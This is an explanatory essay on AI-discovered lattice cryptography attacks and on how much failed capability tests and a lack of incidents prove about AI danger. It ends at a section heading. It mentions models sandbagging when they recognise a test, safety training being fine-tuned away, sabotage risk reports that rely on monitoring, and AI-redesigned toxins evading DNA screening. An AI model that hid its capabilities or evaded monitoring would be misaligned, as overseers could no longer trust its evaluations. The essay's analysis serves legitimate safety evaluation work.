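Two standards matter here. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which let a computer check who issued a message or a piece of software. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, and the messaging apps Signal and iMessage use it, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). ML-DSA is less common. Companies hurried to adopt ML-KEM because a spy can record encrypted traffic today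 and decrypt it years later, whereas an attacker gains nothing from signatures until they can forge them.

Describing a general lattice takes a lot of data, which makes keys large. The standards save space by using *structured* lattices, built from blocks that follow an algebraic pattern. Cryptographers call the size of each block the degree, n, and the number of blocks the rank, k. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has two blocks of size 256.

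But an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson worried about this in 2022, when NIST was settling on its standards. In Aaronson (2026), *Now It Can Be Told*, he recalls asking why people did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

### A faster attack that is slower at every size in use

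Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that does exploit the pattern. Anthropic gave drafts of its papers to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, shared the results with the US government, and published them on 30 November. The outside cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which released its own assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, for a fixed number of blocks, as

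n^O(log n)

The O means "at most some constant times", and the notation does not specify the constant. If we call it c and take logarithms to base 2, the running time is n^(c log2 n), which equals 2^(c(log2 n)^2) because n = 2^(log2 n).

Mathematicians call this *quasi-polynomial* growth. It is slower than the exponential growth that cryptographers want from a hard problem. If an exponential attack takes 2^(n/2) operations, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of operations from 2^128 to 2^256. With c equal to 1, the same doubling raises the number for the quasi-polynomial attack only from 2^64 to 2^81.

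But the constant c is not necessarily 1, and a large value can make the new attack useless in practice. An *asymptotic result* describes how the computation required grows as a problem gets very large, and it may be irrelevant at the sizes in use. The following table compares the same exponential attack with a quasi-polynomial one in which c is 20. Both formulas are invented for illustration.

| Block size n | Older attack, 2^(n/2) | New attack, 2^(20(log2 n)^2) |
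|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2880 |
| 6,400 | 2^3200 | about 2^3197 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3920 |

The new attack has an advantage only above a block size of about 6,400. At 256 it is useless, even though the proof that it eventually gains an advantage is correct.

The real attack has the same problem. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimated that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The number 2^1000 has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The new attack needs vastly more computation than the older attacks, which are already far beyond what anyone can carry out.

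The design of the standards also works against the new attack. The attack gains its advantage as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. Adding blocks makes the attack much slower, because its full running time is n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the number of blocks, k. If the invented constant of 20 came from 5k^2 with two blocks, four blocks would raise it to 80, and the running time at n = 256 would go from 2^1280 to 2^5120.

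Researchers could also lower the constant. Cutting it from 20 to 2 would let the new attack run in 2^128 steps at n = 256, the same as the older one, and a constant of 1 would reduce that to 2^64. Aaronson stresses that researchers very often improve the constants in a new algorithm. The proof therefore doesn't show how much faster the attack can get at n = 256, which users of the standards need to know.

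### Broken in theory, safe in practice

Aaronson wrote that some of the main post-quantum schemes were "not really 'post-quantum' at all", while Ryan, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, told companies that already use the standards to do nothing for now. Both can be right, because they mean different things by a hard problem. Theorists judge difficulty by how fast the required computation grows with the problem's size, and the new algorithm shows that it grows much more slowly than people believed. Engineers look at the computation needed for an attack at the size in use, which has not changed.

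Aaronson agreed that the danger was not imminent. He gave three reasons: the attack needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge, and companies apparently do not use these lattice schemes by themselves. The third reason is weaker than it looks. Companies usually pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve scheme, so an attacker has to break both. This protects users if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but anyone with a quantum computer big enough for the lattice attack could also break the elliptic-curve scheme.

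After Anthropic released the full paper, Aaronson added in an update that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the overhead of extra blocks (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). A practical attack would therefore need both a very large quantum computer and a much more efficient algorithm. Outsiders can follow progress on both, so a company that relies on ML-KEM may get some warning.

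Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" and have no practical consequences for today's security systems. These statements are consistent because trusting an encryption scheme means expecting that nobody will find a practical attack for as long as the data must stay secret. The new algorithm is not a practical attack at n = 256, but it removes one reason for believing that none exists. That matters more for medical records or diplomatic cables, which a spy could record now and try to decrypt in 2050, than for a password that will change next month.

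The papers also contained reassuring results. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG considered all this meaningful evidence that they are secure. The models' failure to find an attack is weaker evidence than a proof, because another model or a longer search might succeed.

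### Two weeks of outside review

The review group was new when it assessed the papers. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website listed 21 cryptographers from universities, research institutions and industry, all serving in a personal capacity. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group on social media and then clarified that it was independent of the company. The website did not explain how the group chooses what to review or whether it has any formal authority.

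Some of CIRG's members work on lattice cryptography. They are best able to find a mistake, but they also have a stake in the field's reputation. CIRG still urged NIST to prioritise standards based on a wider range of mathematics, even if the alternatives are less efficient, so its recommendations do not look like a defence of the field.

Two weeks gave reviewers of the Anthropic papers a reasonable chance of catching flaws like those in two other quantum algorithms for lattice problems. Other researchers found the critical mistake in the 2024 lattice attack in eight days. Daniel Simon proposed another algorithm in August 2026, and by the middle of the month three researchers had proved that no repair to the analysis could make it work (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026).

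The reviewers also estimated the resources that the attack, as written, would need. They used AI models to help optimise the attack and calculate the estimate, which may have introduced errors. But the estimate is so far above what is feasible that the attack would be impractical even if the estimate were much too high.

They could not establish in two weeks how little computation a better version might need. CIRG expects improvements soon, but considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Ryan expected that working out the consequences for the standards would take weeks or months. The 2^1000 figure is therefore good evidence about one algorithm in November 2026, but it does not set a minimum for the computation a future attack would need.

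The group still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, even though the result lowers confidence in the new standards, because the alternative is to keep using RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. CIRG advised adopters to choose the highest security level that each application can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and design systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. These steps require relatively few resources and would help against an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Ben-Sasson also argues against relying on one kind of mathematics. He promotes hash-based cryptography, which his company has an interest in, but he does not suggest abandoning lattices immediately.

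### Weaknesses that outsiders cannot examine

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, published a joint statement by three US agencies. The agencies wrote that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected "some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, they had concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Read strictly, this wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but not immediate.

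On the same day, the NSA issued guidance telling the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately and to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites and software companies use widely. The NSA did not state that anyone had broken these methods, and it left the lattice standards unchanged, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Eight technology companies backed the call. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes an academic cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

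Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Neither company is publishing its methods or the exact dates of discovery.

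Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms, so outsiders have tried to work out which they are. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied the NSA's guidance and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He argued that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without better quantum hardware, and no agency had mentioned such hardware. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people after receiving a briefing to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Tsai (2026) quotes both men in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

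Valsorda's inference depends heavily on which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove. But Matishak and Martin note that none of those algorithms had been approved for national security systems. The agency could have listed them for that reason alone, so the list is weaker evidence than it seems. Other hints are consistent with his conclusion. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a common elliptic curve, was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought that people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian (2026) collects these remarks in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and warns that they may or may not rest on inside information.

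VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the secret findings are also an argument for a capability that nobody has demonstrated. Unlike in the lattice case, outsiders cannot redo the estimate of how much computing power is needed.

| Claim | What an outsider can do |
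|---|---|
| HAWK lost about half its bits of security | Read the paper and try the attack on the weakened version |
| The lattice algorithm has the stated running time | Check the proof |
| The lattice attack costs far more than 2^1000 operations at the smallest standard sizes | Redo the estimate from the published algorithm |
| Anthropic found no better lattice attack for ordinary computers | Look for one, but trust Anthropic about how hard it searched |
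| The secret weaknesses are real | Trust the companies and the agencies |
| The secret weaknesses pose no immediate threat | Trust the same people |
| The secret weaknesses affect particular algorithms | Guess from official guidance and leaks |

Many people have vouched for the secret findings, but not independently. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid. The NSA had briefed the centre after learning of the weaknesses from the companies. An outsider who treats the companies, the NSA, the centre and Cloudflare as four separate confirmations is probably counting much of the same evidence several times. The centre's statement still adds some support, because it employs people who could recognise a bad argument, but it has not described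 what they checked.

The companies' actions are better evidence than their announcements. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, though they had expected to take several more years. Soghoian points out that a rushed migration is more expensive than a planned one and can take important systems down. A company would be unlikely to accept that expense and risk for a finding it did not believe, so the weaknesses are probably serious. But the new schedule gives outsiders little idea of how soon anyone could exploit them.

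CIRG asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, so that outsiders would have to take less on trust. A company could publish much of this without revealing a working attack. It could also let a larger group of cryptographers examine the secret findings and report whether they agree with the companies about the danger. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and would prefer that NIST, rather than the NSA, speak for it publicly.

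### The reported request to stop looking

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, wrote that the request came weeks before the public warning and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

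Later reports differ on whether all the labs paused. On 6 December VandeHei wrote that this was unclear, but Reuters reported the same day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research and give the agency a first look at important findings. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement, so most of what the public knows about the request comes from anonymous sources.

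Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes the main public case against slowing this research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to respond, but she distinguishes this caution about publication from slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, that nobody can assume a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that adversaries can continue if legitimate researchers stop. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. This gives her a commercial interest in the field, but readers can assess her argument without relying on her word.

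Recent events give her some support. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses separately within a few months of each other, which suggests that a third group with a similar model could find them too. The companies have not revealed whether they found the same ones. The lattice papers were also hard to keep secret. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a scrambled version of a paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson, someone then used AI models to guess titles until one matched.

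The best argument for a pause is that research can help an adversary directly. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work. An adversary could use a stolen attack at once, but might need years to develop one from nothing. Goldwasser's argument is strongest if rivals are likely to find the same weaknesses soon anyway, and weakest if they are far behind but good at stealing. Outsiders lack the evidence to tell which is true. A pause would also leave some risk of theft, because the labs would still hold their existing findings and the models that produced them.

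A pause would help most if defenders used the time to replace the vulnerable systems, but that will be slow. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum keys and until 2035 to finish the migration. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old standards. Unless the new deadlines are years earlier, a pause of a few months would end with most of the old encryption still in use.

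## What failed tests and a lack of incidents show

Anthropic's models looked for a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and found none, and the cryptographers who reviewed the work counted this as evidence that those lattices are secure. Developers reason similarly when a new model fails a test for a dangerous capability and they conclude that it is safe to release. Others draw a similar conclusion because AI has caused no known catastrophe. How much either observation proves depends on how likely someone was to notice the capability if it existed.

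### The inability argument

An *inability argument* is a case that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if someone removes every safeguard. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares such a model to an infant who can't steal a diamond because he can't walk yet. If the would-be robber were instead an adult in jail, the diamond would be safe only while the jail held him.

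To argue from failed tests that a model is not dangerous, a developer first lists the ways someone could do serious harm with it. For each one, the developer designs a harmless task that the model would need to be able to do to help. It then trains the model on these tasks, for example by showing it how people do them, and tests it. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it could not help with the harmful activities either.

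That conclusion can be wrong even if the developer runs every test correctly. The harm may be possible without the tested skill. The training may have failed to bring out what the model can do, or users may improve the model after its release. Attackers may also think of a plan that the developer's team missed. Clymer and colleagues expect every team to miss some plans, so they advise developers to show a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of each task. A model that cannot find a flaw in a simple practice program is much further from being able to attack a real network than one that completes most of a realistic exercise.

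Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, find two premises behind such arguments. The first is that if a model doesn't show a capability in tests, it probably can't cause harm with it. The second is that testers will see warning signs, in the form of lesser skills, before a model gains the dangerous one. Developers need the second premise to justify further training, because a model could become dangerous between one round of tests and the next.

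In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt both premises. A test can prove that a model has a skill, but no known method can show that testers have drawn out the model's best performance. Warning signs may also come too late, because one improvement could give a model both the lesser skill and the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some skills probably come in order, since a model will learn basic programming before it can hide malicious code in a complicated program. But they think nobody can yet show this rigorously. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

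Clymer and colleagues are more optimistic. They think tests can provide strong evidence if the margin of safety is large, as it was for GPT-2, an early language model that could do very little. Both arguments fail if the test is weak, so the dispute is mostly about whether a developer can show that its test was strong.

### What a negative result does to a probability

Suppose that before any testing a reviewer sees a 30 percent chance that a model has some dangerous capability. If the capability is there, the test catches it 70 percent of the time. If it isn't there, the test still raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, perhaps because the model found the answers online. (All these numbers are invented.)

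Now picture 1,000 models like this one. On average, 300 have the capability and the test misses 90 of them. The other 700 lack it, and the test clears 665. That makes 755 negative results, of which 90, or 12 percent, are wrong. In general, if p is the starting probability, s the share of capable models that the test catches and f the false alarm rate, then

P(capable | negative result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

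| Share of capable models the test catches | Capable models missed, out of 300 | Chance of the capability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 24% |
| 70% | 90 | 12% |
| 95% | 15 | 2% |

The false alarm rate makes little difference here, since raising it to 20 percent would only increase the 12 percent chance to 14 percent. The starting probability matters much more. If the reviewer had started at 80 percent, even the best test in the table would leave a 17 percent chance.

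Nobody knows the catch rate, which is the share of capable models that a test would detect. To measure it directly, testers would need models that they know have the capability, and there are none if nobody has demonstrated it. They can estimate the rate from tests of similar but harmless skills, though the estimate may not carry over. A reviewer might start with a 30 percent probability that a model has the capability, and think the test is equally likely to catch 95 percent of capable models or only 30 percent. If the model then fails the test, the reviewer should lower that probability to about 14 percent.

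A second negative result can lower the chance that the model has the capability from 12 percent to 4 percent, if the second test also catches 70 percent of capable models and its misses are independent of the first test's. But if the model lacks a tool it needs in both tests, they may miss exactly the same models, in which case the chance stays at 12 percent however many such tests the developer runs.

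Barnett and Thiergart write that failing to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That is right when the test's catch rate (its chance of finding a capability the model has) is low or unknown, but it is too strong as a general rule. When the catch rate is high, finding nothing could lower the probability that the model has the capability from 30 percent to 2 percent, which would change many decisions.

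### No success in a hundred tries

A test can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model fails a task 100 times in a row. Its true success rate may be zero, but a model that succeeds 3 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the *rule of three*. After n failures and no successes, they can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from asking which success rate, p, would give n straight failures only 5 percent of the time:

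(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p is roughly 3/n.

With 100 failures in a row, the upper limit on the success rate is 3 percent. Like the bounds on collider risk, this limit is not an estimate of the actual rate. A 3 percent rate would mean 300 successes in 10,000 tries, and an attacker with a script can easily make that many tries. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

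Developers often make far fewer attempts than that. In tests that OpenAI published in August 2025, models tried 30 times to break into each of five practice computer networks, and no model broke into any of them unaided. Thirty failures are consistent with a success rate of almost 10 percent. At 10 percent, an attacker who tried 12 times would have a 72 percent chance of getting in at least once.

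Whether repeated failures stop an attacker depends on the target. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's gpt-oss model would need 367 tries at each challenge to solve 75 percent of a set of professional hacking challenges. Someone using their own computer to search public code for flaws could make that many tries, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

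The rule of three assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the tries are independent. Running more tries reduces the risk that a capable model failed through bad luck, but it doesn't correct for poor elicitation. For example, if a model fails because it loses track of what it has done, another thousand tries in the same setup will mostly repeat the mistake, while software that gives it a memory might let it succeed right away.

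### One model, two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a public test, show how much elicitation can matter. The test consists of small computer games with no instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. It measures reasoning in unfamiliar situations, not danger.

According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in an adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. If a developer had set a capability threshold of 80 percent on a test like this, the model would have exceeded it only in the adapted setup.

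The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap. Its best scores were 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in the adapted one. At OpenAI's low reasoning effort setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98 percent. The best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. Testers who used only the standard setup would have underestimated the model's best score by about 37 points.

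ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports both scores because they serve different purposes. The standard setup compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. The adapted score is the relevant one for ruling out a dangerous capability, since an attacker has no reason to stick to the standard setup.

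Hacking tests have produced even larger gaps. In one test that Barnett and Thiergart describe, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested, and then better supporting software alone might not reveal what it can do.

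### From below 1 percent to 100 in eight months

A negative result can also go out of date quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 percent on the benchmark's games, all of which people could solve. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs in which two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1 percent. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent came in September, and by 18 November TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

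The March result was correct about the models available then, but the results from that spring gave little sign of what developers would release in the autumn. Models released in between may have had middling scores, which someone testing every new model would have seen. But ARC Prize found that once a model has understood the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, which leaves less room for a gradual warning.

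In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. Before the launch, the organisers had thought that models might eventually solve the games but would need many more moves than people do.

Dangerous capabilities may develop more slowly, particularly those that need laboratory work. Still, a developer can rely on seeing warning signs first only if the time between tests is shorter than the time from the first sign to the danger. If models can go from almost complete failure to success in less than six months, a developer that tests twice a year can't rely on this.

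### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the larger version for harmful use and tested the result, because testing the model only as released would have shown little about what an attacker could do with it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

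Researchers began by rewarding a model for answering dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. The released version had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but the retrained version scored above the estimated level of human experts. A score of zero can therefore result from safety training rather than a lack of knowledge, and anyone who can remove that training can get the answers.

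For biology, the team then trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted. For hacking, they gave it a command line and a web browser and trained it on 264 practice challenges. They blocked websites that contained the solutions, because a model that looked them up would have caused a false alarm.

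The biology training helped, but the retrained model beat OpenAI's earlier model o3 on only one of the company's own biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest. It was also worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests and found the model about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a leading open model from China. The hacking training made little difference. Other techniques, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat, and OpenAI released it.

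Much of this case depends on o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a weaker model would be too. But METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, points out that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in protocols. A fault in that test would have weakened the case for both models.

The training method is another possible weakness. OpenAI's team relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and earns rewards for success. Clymer and colleagues consider this less reliable for ruling out a capability than training on human demonstrations, because a model that never finds the right approach never earns the reward. But they wrote that in early 2024, and developers have improved reinforcement learning a lot since then. OpenAI's team also found that training on worked examples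 did not help with hacking either. Both points make it less likely that the choice of method hid a large hacking ability. OpenAI's paper reports no similar comparison for biology.

Wallace and colleagues also list limits of their study. Their training data was small and left out some skills, the software around the model was simple, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They did not retrain rival open models either, so those models may be better than they looked. If so, gpt-oss was less of an advance than it seemed, which would strengthen the case for releasing it. But the team warned that small advances can add up.

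Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, saw an early draft and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11.

| What reviewers asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA is reliable | Fixed faults that had inflated scores, reran the models and added a similar test with unpublished questions |
| Train on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with inserted mistakes |
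| Separate refusals from real failures | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Show how scores change with more attempts | Published curves for biology and hacking tests |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |
| Use the best of several attempts in every test | Declined, expecting little gain |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria, as too unlike real laboratory work | Declined, because no other test covered the same skill |

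METR had made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI says it carried out eight of them and partly addressed another, the request for clear criteria. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. This is the most serious gap left by the review, because outsiders can see that the model scored below o3 but don't know what score would have stopped the release.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but kept its conclusions. The changes OpenAI adopted improved the tests, so the review supports the study's findings about the model in August 2025. It gives much less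 support to the decision to release, because the weights will stay in circulation while other people improve the software that runs them.

### When a developer can no longer rule a threshold out

OpenAI could point to tests that gpt-oss had failed, but developers have fewer such failures to cite as models improve. One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy has been whether a model could do the work of the company's junior AI researchers. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold had become harder and more subjective.

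A developer can grade a model on short research tasks, but a model may pass them all and still be unable to choose a good question or to notice, three weeks into a project, that the approach is failing. Once a model passes the short tasks, the tests no longer help rule out that it has reached the threshold, but they don't show that it has. The developer then has to rely on the opinions of people who work with the model. Those people may have different jobs in mind, and they work for a company with an interest in the answer.

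Anthropic turned to *sabotage risk reports*, which assess the danger that a model could use its access to computers and research to undermine the people relying on it. In such a report, a developer can accept that a model is very capable and argue that it is unlikely to attempt sabotage, or that monitoring would catch it. Clymer and colleagues had predicted this kind of change in 2024. They expected developers to rely first on evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, then on controls, and later on evidence that it can be trusted, because a model useful enough to do half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. A developer that makes this change no longer has to prove that the model can't do something, but it has to predict how the model will behave, which is harder.

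### What a quiet record can show

Observed use seems to avoid the problems of artificial tests, because real attackers choose their own methods and tools. When someone uses a capability to cause harm, the evidence is hard to dispute. In the tests that OpenAI published in August 2025, no model broke into a practice network unaided. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents could break into a real one.

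Developers also publish reports of misuse they have detected. Wallace and colleagues cite reports of criminals and other hostile groups using language models to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords, and code that exploits software flaws. Such reports are good evidence of attempts to misuse AI and of the methods people try. They are much weaker evidence of uplift, since someone who used a model to write a phishing message might have written one just as good without it. They also cover only the misuse that a developer noticed on its own service and chose to report, so a rise in published cases may mean more misuse or better detection.

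The absence of a catastrophe is harder to interpret. Estimating the risk of a rare event takes a long record, and AI models capable of serious harm have not existed for long. If a capable model had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 97 percent chance of no catastrophe in three years. A reviewer who started with a 30 percent chance that the model was capable should therefore still put it at about 29 percent after three years without one. The absence of incidents is much stronger evidence when the harm would be frequent. If a model enabled anyone to shut down a hospital's computers, there would probably be cases within weeks.

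Incidents may also go undetected. A company can monitor people who use a model on its servers, but not those who download the model and run it on their own computers. Even if investigators find an attacker, they may never learn that an AI system helped. Some harms also take time to prepare, so six months without an incident does little to rule out a plan that would take two years.

Safeguards may also explain a lack of incidents. If a developer blocks dangerous requests and nothing bad happens, the blocking may have worked, the model may have been harmless, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. The lack of incidents is therefore a poor reason to remove the safeguards. Users can strip the safeguards from downloaded models, so a lack of harm from those models would be better evidence of inability, but nobody can monitor how people use them.

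A developer can learn more from a lack of detected incidents if it estimates in advance how many a dangerous model would cause and how many its monitoring would catch. Suppose it expects a dangerous model to cause four serious incidents in a year and its monitoring to catch half of them. It would then expect to detect two, and if incidents happen independently, the chance of detecting none from a dangerous model is about 14 percent. A year with no detected incidents would lower the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 30 percent to between 5 and 6 percent. If the monitoring catches only one incident in ten, the same result would lower it only to 22 percent.

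## Evidence from biology: computer designs, harmless substitutes and controlled trials

Nobody can safely or lawfully test whether an AI model helps novices make a dangerous virus by having them try to make one. Rules on ordinary research are also becoming stricter. The New York Times (2026) reports that the US National Institutes of Health introduced a policy in summer 2026 that would bar scientists from experiments that make biological agents more harmful. The policy mostly excludes research done only on a computer.

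Reviewers have to rely on computer designs that nobody builds, tests with harmless proteins and viruses, and trials in which people write plans or do safe laboratory work.

### Designs that nobody built

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a machine-learning model had taken under six hours to generate about 40,000 new chemicals that it predicted to be toxic. The researchers made none of them. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that such predictions don't account for whether a chemist can make the molecule, or whether it can get past the body's barriers and act on the right target. The 2022 study showed how easily someone could use a drug-discovery tool for a harmful purpose, but it is poor evidence of how many of the 40,000 chemicals would have poisoned people.

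Companies that sell custom DNA use software to check each order for sequences that resemble known hazards, such as the gene for a toxin. In a larger study in October 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested whether AI could defeat this safeguard. They used AI design tools to rewrite hazardous proteins with different sequences that should still fold into a similar shape. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, they generated more than 75,000 variants, and thousands got past the software.

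The team then worked with the software's makers on a fix. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the updated software flagged 97 percent of the rewritten sequences. The remaining 3 percent could still matter, because an attacker needs only one sequence that gets through screening and works.

Nobody knew whether any of the rewritten toxins worked, because the team did no laboratory testing and relied on computer predictions of each protein's shape. If a rewritten toxin is no longer poisonous, the software has let through a harmless order. The researchers tested the screening software itself, so the study is direct evidence that it missed rewritten sequences. Whether an attacker could have used this gap to obtain a working hazardous protein was still a matter of argument.

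The National Academies committee judged that even a working designed toxin would probably threaten people only locally, because toxins don't spread from person to person as viruses can.

The researchers also had to decide how much to publish. Other scientists needed the sequences to check the work, but an attacker could use a list of sequences that evade screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the tiered access to the data and methods that the team set up with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers apply to IBBIS to see the sensitive material. This lets outsiders check more than they can of the secret cryptographic findings of 2026, though anyone who doesn't apply for access still has to rely on other people's checks.

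### Testing with harmless proteins

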